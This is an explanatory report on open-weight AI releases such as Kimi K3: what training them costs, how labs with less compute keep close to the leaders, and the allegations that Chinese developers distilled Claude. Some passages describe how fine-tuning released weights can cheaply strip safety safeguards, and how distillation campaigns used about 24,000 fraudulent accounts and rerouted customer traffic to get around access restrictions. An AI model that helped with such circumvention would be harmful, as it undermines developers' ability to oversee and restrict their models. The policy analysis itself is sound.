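# How open-weight releases get around the cost of training frontier AI

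## What does it mean to get around the cost of training?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that store what the model learned in training, and a person who has them can run and change the model without going through its developer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At that cost, few organisations try, but some of those that do then publish the weights.

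Kimi K3 is a clear recent case of outsiders getting for free a model that only a few firms could have made. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched it as an online service in mid-July 2026. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. K3 scored 57 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That made it frontier-class, meaning close in measured ability to the best models publicly available at the time. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Moonshot published the model's 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July and told developers around the world that they could download, run and adapt it.

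Moonshot paid to train the model, and everyone else avoided that expense. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had raised $2 billion that May at a valuation above $20 billion. How much difference this makes depends on what people can do with the released weights and how much it still costs to do it.

### Weights, training and inference

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. A weight (used here interchangeably with "parameter") sets how strongly one unit influences another. During training, an algorithm feeds the network text, measures the error in its predictions of what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that, after enough repetitions, much of what the model has learned is stored in the weights.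 Researchers measure the amount of training as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used.

Developers train models in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the network is trained on an enormous body of general text and other data. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports using 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, for an earlier Moonshot model. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs work before it is much use as an assistant.

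In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones according to an automatic check or human judgement. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference, and it takes computing power every time somebody uses the model.

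Post-training alone can improve a model a great deal. Z.ai, a Chinese developer known in China as Zhipu, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training. The score on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, rose from 46.2 to 66.9, according to launch figures in *智谱正式发布GLM-5.3* (2026), a report from the technology news site IT之家. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with substantially more computing spent on post-training. The model's score on an in-house test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. An outsider can likewise continue training from published weights, though matching what Z.ai or Moonshot did would presumably take a lot of computing power.

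K3, like most of the large open-weight models, is a mixture of experts. Its designers split much of the network into 896 smaller sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing mechanism picks 16 of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the download, gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, which are those that take part in processing any given token. The number of active parameters, less than 4% of the total, largely determines how much calculation the model needs. Memory use depends on the total, because the next token may need different experts and the machine has to keep all of them available.

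### What a release includes

People often call these models open source. The Chinese press does so routinely, and in People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) the newspaper explained to its readers that for AI models the phrase primarily means open weights. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone may read the code, rebuild the program and pass it on. The equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and the training data, and most developers keep at least the data to themselves. Without code and data nobody outside can reproduce the model from scratch, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out. An open-weight release therefore hands over a finished model and rather less of the knowledge needed to make another. (Moonshot was more generous than it had to be: along with K3's weights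 it put out a technical report and some of the infrastructure it had used in training.)

Open-weight models also differ in their licences. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 requires a company that sells access to hosted models to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Z.ai requires only institutions with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Open-source purists would object to both conditions, but for questions of safety it makes sense to count a model as open-weight whatever its licence, because a licence restrains only people who intend to obey it or whom the developer can catch. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's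 models in violation of Meta's licence.

The usual alternative to a release is access through a service. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, or those of an authorised host, and outsiders send requests through an app or an API, which lets other software use the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it a little more on their own examples, without giving them the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a spectrum of options, from models that outsiders have no access to, to models whose weights, data and code are all free for any use.

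The important step on that spectrum for safety is making the weights available to download. As long as a developer runs the model itself, it can watch for abuse, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. After a release, it can do these things only on its own service. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

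### Four barriers, and which of them a release removes

Training a model from scratch, obtaining a model's weights, running the model, and modifying it are separate tasks, and each takes money or skill.

When a developer releases a model's weights, others avoid the cost of training if they are content to start from that model. A group that wants a new and better base model still needs its own pre-training run, and downloading K3 does not provide the chips, data or engineers for one.

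An open-weight release makes the weights nearly free to obtain. The K3 files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026) and are available on Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. Downloading them would take about three and a half hours on a gigabit internet connection, and they would fit on a large external hard drive.

Interconnected, a newsletter on AI, described the computing resources needed to run K3 as "considerable", and analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few users to run it on their own machines. Even Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch because demand had outrun its computing capacity, Krywko writes. Most people who want to use K3 will pay someone else to run it. But unlike users of a closed model, they can choose a host other than the developer. A user who dislikes one host's rules can look for another, or rent the hardware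 and run K3 themselves.

Modifying a model takes data, computing power and skill, but far less of each than making it did. Cursor, a company that sells AI tools to programmers, used Kimi to help build its coding model, Composer 2, according to Fortune. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. The same method can also weaken a model's safeguards. Özcan and colleagues write that people can fine-tune an open-weight model to change its behaviour at minimal cost and effort, and they cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while training it for something harmless.

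A released model can also help train a different one. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Fortune reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early post-training data for its own model, Inkling. Distillation needs only the outputs, so it also works with a closed model if that model's developer allows it or doesn't notice.

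### Why the gap matters for safety

Several arguments about AI safety depend on the high cost of training, and their common core is the concentration argument. A highly capable AI system costs so much to build that only a few organisations can have one, and a few organisations are easier to watch, regulate and hold to an agreement than thousands would be.

The weak point is the word "have", because high costs show only that few organisations can build such a system, and the conclusion requires that few can control one. This difference is hardly visible with closed models, since an outsider would have to steal a copy of Claude Fable 5 and almost nobody can train an equivalent. The barrier to training (the money, chips and skill needed to make a frontier-class model from scratch) therefore also keeps people away from the weights. Releasing the weights separates this barrier from the barrier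 to access, which is whatever a person needs in order to obtain, run and modify a model that somebody else has trained. When Moonshot published K3, anybody with enough disk space could hold a copy, although the number of organisations able to train such a model did not change.

How much this weakens the concentration argument depends partly on the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated the lag at under a year. If dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, the lag is the time governments and companies have to prepare. The answer also depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models and other tools. A release may add little if similar weights are already available. But Bengio and colleagues warn that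 small additions, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

Not everyone wants the cost of training to remain a barrier. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes the closed approach of Western companies as an "oligopoly" that keeps AI's benefits in a few hands, and presents open weights as the remedy. Both sides see the same concentration but disagree about whether it protects people or shuts them out.

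### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Companies were publishing the weights of large language models before the current Chinese releases. Meta helped popularise the practice in 2023 with Llama, though its licence is restrictive enough that Bengio and colleagues do not count the Llama models as open source. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. It performed comparably to OpenAI's closed o1 on several benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 followed in July 2025 with a trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, but kept its most capable systems closed.

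The models then grew quickly. Before K3, the largest Chinese ones were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the delivery company Meituan's LongCat-2.0, each with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, a Reuters story in Prothom Alo. K3 nearly doubled that in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion. But smaller models can score as well. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, and the base model it shares with GLM-5.2 has only 753 billion parameters. IT之家 reported that GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as K3. (K3 had 57 in July. Artificial Analysis revised the index in early August, which probably explains the difference.) Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which has as many parameters as K3, in October and had published its weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

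Each of these last three models stayed closed for two weeks or less. Moonshot sold access to K3 for eleven days before it published the weights, and to K3.1 Pro for a little under two weeks. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for fourteen days, saying the model was good enough at finding software vulnerabilities that the company wanted extra time for safety evaluation before releasing them.

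## What does it cost to train the models that are given away?

Developers rarely disclose what a model cost them. Outsiders can estimate it roughly from the number of operations training needed, which depends largely on the model's size and the amount of text it learned from, and from the chips' known speed and rental price. For Kimi K3, this method gives about $30 million to $60 million for the main training run. The work Moonshot had to do before that run probably cost several times as much.

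### Counting the operations

The usual formula is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When the network makes a prediction, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then works back through the network to find out how much each weight contributed to the error, and that takes about four more operations.

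Anyone who used K3's total parameters for N, instead of its active ones, would overstate its compute about 27 times.

The formula ignores some of the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text, and people normally apply it to pre-training alone. For Moonshot's earlier models it seems good enough. *Kimi K2* gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which makes 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot later trained that model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images to make Kimi K2.5, which brings the total to 5.9 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and spending in AI, puts K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴. (It may well have used the same formula, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.)

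For K3, N is 104.2 billion, according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report*, a commentary on Moonshot's technical report. D is harder. NVIDIA (2026), which offers K3 on its own servers, lists the amount of training text as undisclosed. K2.5 had seen about 30 trillion tokens by the end of pre-training, so 20 to 40 trillion is a reasonable guess for K3, but it is a guess. It gives:

6 × 104.2 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP

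6 × 104.2 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is roughly four to eight times the compute of K2, and the increase was deliberate. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's researchers argued that open-weight developers had been improving their post-training quickly while their base models stayed at around a trillion parameters. The researchers expected the gap to the best closed models to widen if that continued. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so each token in K3's training took more than twice as many operations as one in V4-Pro's.

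Moonshot AI also claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2. If this means the company now needs 2.5 times less compute to reach a given result, a developer using 2025 methods would have needed roughly 3 to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train an equally good model.

### Turning operations into dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars using three assumptions. The first is that the models were trained on Nvidia's H800 chip, which can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the precision they assume for most models. The second is that training runs achieve 15% to 35% of that maximum, a share called utilisation. This range is a little lower than they usually assume, because the H800 has slower memory and connections than the otherwise similar H100. The third is that each chip rents for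 $1.50 to $3.00 per hour.

With the middle of both ranges, 25% and $2.25, the sum for K3 at 20 trillion tokens goes as follows:

1. In an hour, one chip performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600 ≈ 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.
2. The run needs 1.25 × 10²⁵ ÷ 8.9 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 14 million chip-hours, usually called GPU-hours after the type of chip.
3. At $2.25 an hour, these cost about $32 million.

Training on 40 trillion tokens takes 28 million GPU-hours and costs about $63 million. A cluster of 10,000 of these GPUs would finish that run in four months and the smaller one in two.

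The estimated cost ranges from $15 million, assuming cheap chips, high utilisation and 20 trillion tokens, to $140 million under the opposite assumptions. Denain and Wu assume that a chip runs about one and a half times as fast if the developer trains in FP8, a less precise number format, which would cut the cost by around a third. It is also unclear whether Moonshot used H800s for K3, though its team told Reddit users in November 2025 that it was using them at that time.

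None of these sums includes reinforcement learning, which could add a lot. Denain and Wu assume at most 20% utilisation for that stage, because the model spends much of it generating its own attempts at a task, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Moonshot used reinforcement learning heavily for K3. The company trained nine "teacher" models, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and then combined them into one, according to genaiassembling. Across training and evaluation it created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual machines where the model can run code and change files without doing damage.

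### How the open-weight models compare

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many models and rates its confidence in each estimate. The costs in the last column below assume the same chip, utilisation and price for every model, so they show relative scale rather than the exact amounts companies paid.

| Model and release date | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Approximate rental cost |
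|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | $53 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | $83 million |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | $1.3 billion |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | $170 million |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | $11 million |
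| GLM-4.7, December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Likely | $11 million |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | $15 million |

The four open-weight models took surprisingly similar amounts of compute to train, even though three Chinese companies and one American company made them. Each took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-5, if the figure for GPT-5 is roughly right. Each also took less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, yet all of them score well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen a lot.

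K3 departed from this pattern. Its training took 1.25 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is two to four times the compute used for K2.5 and between a fifth and two-fifths of the estimate for GPT-5.

The training compute of later models is harder to estimate. Epoch AI lists no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6. The speculative estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 differ by a factor of more than seven, although the models came out within a month of each other and scored about the same. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. If so, a developer can spend a billion dollars' worth of compute and get a model no better than one that took far less.

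### Why the famous figures mislead

Some widely reported costs are much smaller. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave a cost of $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3, the base for its R1 reasoning model, and $4.6 million for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2. It compared both figures with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars that American companies spend.

The DeepSeek figure covers only the final training run. The Kimi figure is less well sourced, since it came from an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC. A few days later, Moonshot's co-founder and chief executive, Yang Zhilin, told Reddit users that it was "not an official number", but he didn't give another. He said the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

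The reported $4.6 million could plausibly cover the rental cost of one run. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, the 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP of K2's pre-training would cost between $3.6 million and $17 million, so the reported figure is near the bottom of the range. Epoch AI's estimate for K2 Thinking is higher, at 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $5 million even on the most favourable assumptions. The $4.6 million figure is misleading when people treat it as the price of becoming a company that can make such a model, or compare it with everything OpenAI spends in a year.

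DeepSeek did use much less compute for R1 than OpenAI used for o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. But Epoch also calls many claims about R1's low cost overstated, and building the model cost more than a few million dollars.

### Everything before the final run

Before a developer starts the run that produces a named model, it pays for small-scale experiments, synthetic data and training models that it never releases. A common problem in large runs is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's errors that can spoil days of work. The Kimi Team developed a new training algorithm, MuonClip, partly to prevent this instability. *Kimi K2* reports that the whole run passed without a spike, but the experiments that made this possible added to the cost of developing the model.

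Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. To estimate how much of that spending went to work other than final training runs, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs and compared it with the disclosed total. They also compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

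| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Total for each $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |

The shares are uncertain, especially for MiniMax. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute, and Denain and Wu could only place its cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. They also warn that these are shares of spending. The experiments' share of the actual computation is probably smaller, because chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run. Still, final runs account for a minority of the estimated spending at all three companies.

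If Moonshot divided its spending as MiniMax or Z.ai did, $32 million to $63 million for K3's final run would imply about $140 million to $510 million of R&D compute in total. This estimate is crude because the shares describe a year's work on several models, and K3's experiments also served K3.1 Pro and later models. But it helps explain why Bengio and colleagues cite hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, even though renting the compute for a single run can cost far less.

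Staff salaries add to these costs. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even at DeepSeek's junior rates, a team of 200 would cost $20 million to $40 million a year, about as much as the cheaper version of K3's final run.

The rental method counts only the chip hours used in a model's training run, but a developer needs a cluster before and after the run too. Keeping 10,000 chips for a year at $2.25 an hour each costs nearly $200 million, whether or not they are in use. A company that buys its chips has to pay much of the money upfront. The disclosed figures are too low here, since Z.ai's total covers only computing bought from other companies, not the hardware it owns.

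### What the leading closed developers spend

In 2024, OpenAI's R&D compute was about 14 times that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as those two companies combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

Spending has kept rising in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is more than half of its revenue for the period, and 25 times what MiniMax and Z.ai spent on R&D compute in a full year. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Anthropic's figure presumably includes the cost of running Claude for customers.

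OpenAI's training costs are harder for outsiders to determine. Its total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Those figures come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified.

Anthropic plans to spend far more in the coming years than the $2 billion that Moonshot raised in its May funding round. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the company's stock-market filing, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two may be counting different contracts. On either figure, Anthropic expects to buy far more computing power than it has used so far, and Mowshowitz reports that it has $131 billion on hand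 to start with.

It is hard to say how fast the cost of a single frontier run is growing. By the estimates above, GPT-5 took about three times the compute of GPT-4, released some two and a half years earlier, and Grok 4 took 24 times as much as GPT-4. No comparable estimates exist for the leading closed models of 2026. The trend is clearer for one open-weight developer, Moonshot, which increased its training compute four- to eightfold between K2 and K3. Epoch AI found in April that the gap in training compute between open-weight models and the frontier had grown, though not hugely. It expected leading developers to soon have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each. If they do, K3's extra compute may only have kept Moonshot from falling further behind.

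### How high the barrier is for a newcomer

A newcomer would probably have to spend a few hundred million dollars to train a model like K3 from scratch. Most of that would go on experiments, people and idle chips, and perhaps $30 million to $60 million on the pre-training run itself. Universities and most start-ups could not afford this, but plenty of large companies and middle-sized governments could, so money alone does not limit K3-class training to a handful of organisations.

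Export controls also restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy, so they may be unable to get a cluster even if they have the money for it. Epoch AI notes that some rent computing capacity abroad or smuggle chips in.

Skill is harder to price. For instance, K3's experts are spread across many chips, and if a few experts get more work than the rest, the chips that hold them fall behind and the others sit idle. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* describes the method Moonshot had to devise to spread the work. Moonshot also had to devise a way to compress the data that passes between chips. It has published much of this, so the next team can skip some of the trial and error, which could save a lot of money if experiments are most of the cost. Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier already save money this way, but the evidence was inconclusive. MiniMax spent a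 larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, as you would expect if it could copy what worked, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

Training a model to compete with the best closed ones costs billions of dollars a year, and only a few companies have that much. Because K3 is free to download, a newcomer has little reason to train anything except a better base model, which would cost billions a year.

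## How do developers with a tenth of the computing power stay close?

Moonshot and Z.ai cannot spend billions of dollars a year on compute, yet their models score close to those of companies that do. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined three possible explanations. A developer short of compute can invent better training methods, copy the leading companies' methods, or train on the outputs of those companies' models. Ho asks whether each approach helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If everyone adopts a trick that halves the compute needed for a given result, a company with ten times its rival's compute still has ten times as much.

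The tenfold gap is a rough estimate, and some Chinese developers may have chips that outsiders don't know about. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter American export controls, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. It also cites a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of servers diverted to China. But the spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed to investors was a small fraction of OpenAI's, so hidden chips can't be the whole explanation.

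### Inventing better methods

A shortage of compute can make developers inventive. Ho points out that a company with small training runs loses less when an unproven method fails, while a company planning an enormous run has reason to stick with what worked last time. DeepSeek, for instance, developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

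*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, credits Chinese developers with advances in design and training that are now industry standards. Its examples include step-by-step reasoning and large mixture-of-experts models, which Luong says DeepSeek popularised but did not introduce. Even where the credit is deserved, a standard method helps every developer. Open-weight developers also make their methods easy to adopt. Anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic can read Moonshot's technical report on K3, but neither company publishes nearly as much about its own models.

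Richer companies can also afford more of the experiments needed to find out whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one. Some inventions, including the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, save more compute in larger training runs. Ho notes that the Transformer came from Google and reasoning models from OpenAI, both companies with plenty of compute, and concludes that richer companies may well have an advantage in invention. Anthropic has an obvious interest in controls that would hold back its competitors, but its reasoning agrees with Ho's. It argues that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute and don't substitute for it.

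Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, but such gains are hard to interpret. Developers usually get a figure like this by training a series of smaller models with the old and new recipes, then comparing how much compute each recipe needs to reach the same error in predicting text. If Moonshot did that, the figure describes pre-training and leaves out reinforcement learning and the compute used in the experiments that produced the improvement. It also wouldn't directly measure skills such as coding.

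The claim also compares Moonshot only with its own past. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably improved their methods over the same year, and if their efficiency also rose 2.5 times, Moonshot's gain did not bring it closer to them.

### Copying the leaders

Knowing that something can be done helps a lot. After Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a rough equivalent, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. According to Ho, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and took perhaps half the compute. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Ho has heard second-hand that Anthropic did so in about two weeks.

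Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, see a repeating cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. They find that open-weight developers have taken half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before, although there have been only three eras and they chose the benchmarks for each.

Copying makes it hard for any developer to keep a lead for long, but the copier starts late. Even if MiniMax learned immediately how a rival had made a new model, its own training run might take three months, and the rival would keep working meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not replaced most of their research.

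Richer companies also learn from poorer ones by hiring their staff and reading what they publish. Ho cites an economic estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor measure of model quality, but this effect seems too small to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### Training on the leaders' outputs

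Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is more promising for developers trying to catch up than for the leader, which has no better model to learn from. The leader can distil its own model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, but this does not push the frontier forward.

DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. K2's pre-training used nearly 4,000 times as much text.

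The table gives the results on three tests. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, MATH is a larger and generally easier set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
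| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model came within five points of R1 on MATH with less than a fifth of its active parameters, but it fell 22 points short on GPQA. The smallest model scored just over a third as high as R1 on AIME. Its 33.8% on GPQA was not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

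The estimated compute saving from distillation depends heavily on the test. According to Ho, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed severalfold when measured by GPQA and a hundredfold or more when measured by MATH. A small model can probably learn the methods for standard mathematics problems from worked examples, but it has less room to store facts about chemistry or biology. Scores on MATH are also near the maximum, so a stronger model has little room to score higher.

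A developer can also choose training tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark and get a score that overstates the model's general ability. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own combination of benchmarks, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better products around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

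Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because the models were the same size, it also used a sixth of the compute. But distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it could have cut compute by a factor of six at most.

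OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

From this patchy evidence, Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. If the true reduction were fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would do about as well as if it had two-fifths, which would bring it much closer to the leader but still leave it behind.

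Distillation also doesn't replace all of a developer's own training. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Ho cites, argues that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many settings, because it has to learn from its own mistakes. Moonshot used reinforcement learning heavily for K3, which would make little sense if copying Claude's answers had been enough.

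### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly distilling Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It traced the accounts through the requests' network addresses and other metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

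Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September with more companies and much larger numbers:

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
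| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

If each exchange averaged about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks that roughly 100 billion tokens could noticeably improve a model's post-training. But some of the counted exchanges may never have become training data. According to Anthropic, some of Moonshot's traffic came from customers who thought they were using Kimi, but Moonshot passed their requests to Claude and saved at least some of the replies.

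Outsiders cannot check the account data, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI has made similar accusations, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House complained of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April. In September three American security agencies issued a joint advisory, which the NSA announced. According to CyberScoop, the agencies argued that the scale of the activity since 2024 showed that distillation was a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. The government may have relied on the companies' own data for some of these claims, so its support is not fully independent confirmation.

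There is less public evidence for a more specific charge about K3. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

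After a White House official accused Moonshot's Kimi of copying from Anthropic, Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that the company must have set a Guinness world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* without disputing the dates. But figures from Cloutier and colleagues put Fable's release in early June, five weeks before K3's. That would still have been tight, although a developer can add distilled examples late in training. According to Anthropic's September account, Moonshot drew mostly on Opus, an older and weaker class of Claude model, so if Moonshot used Claude to train K3, Opus is a likelier source than Fable.

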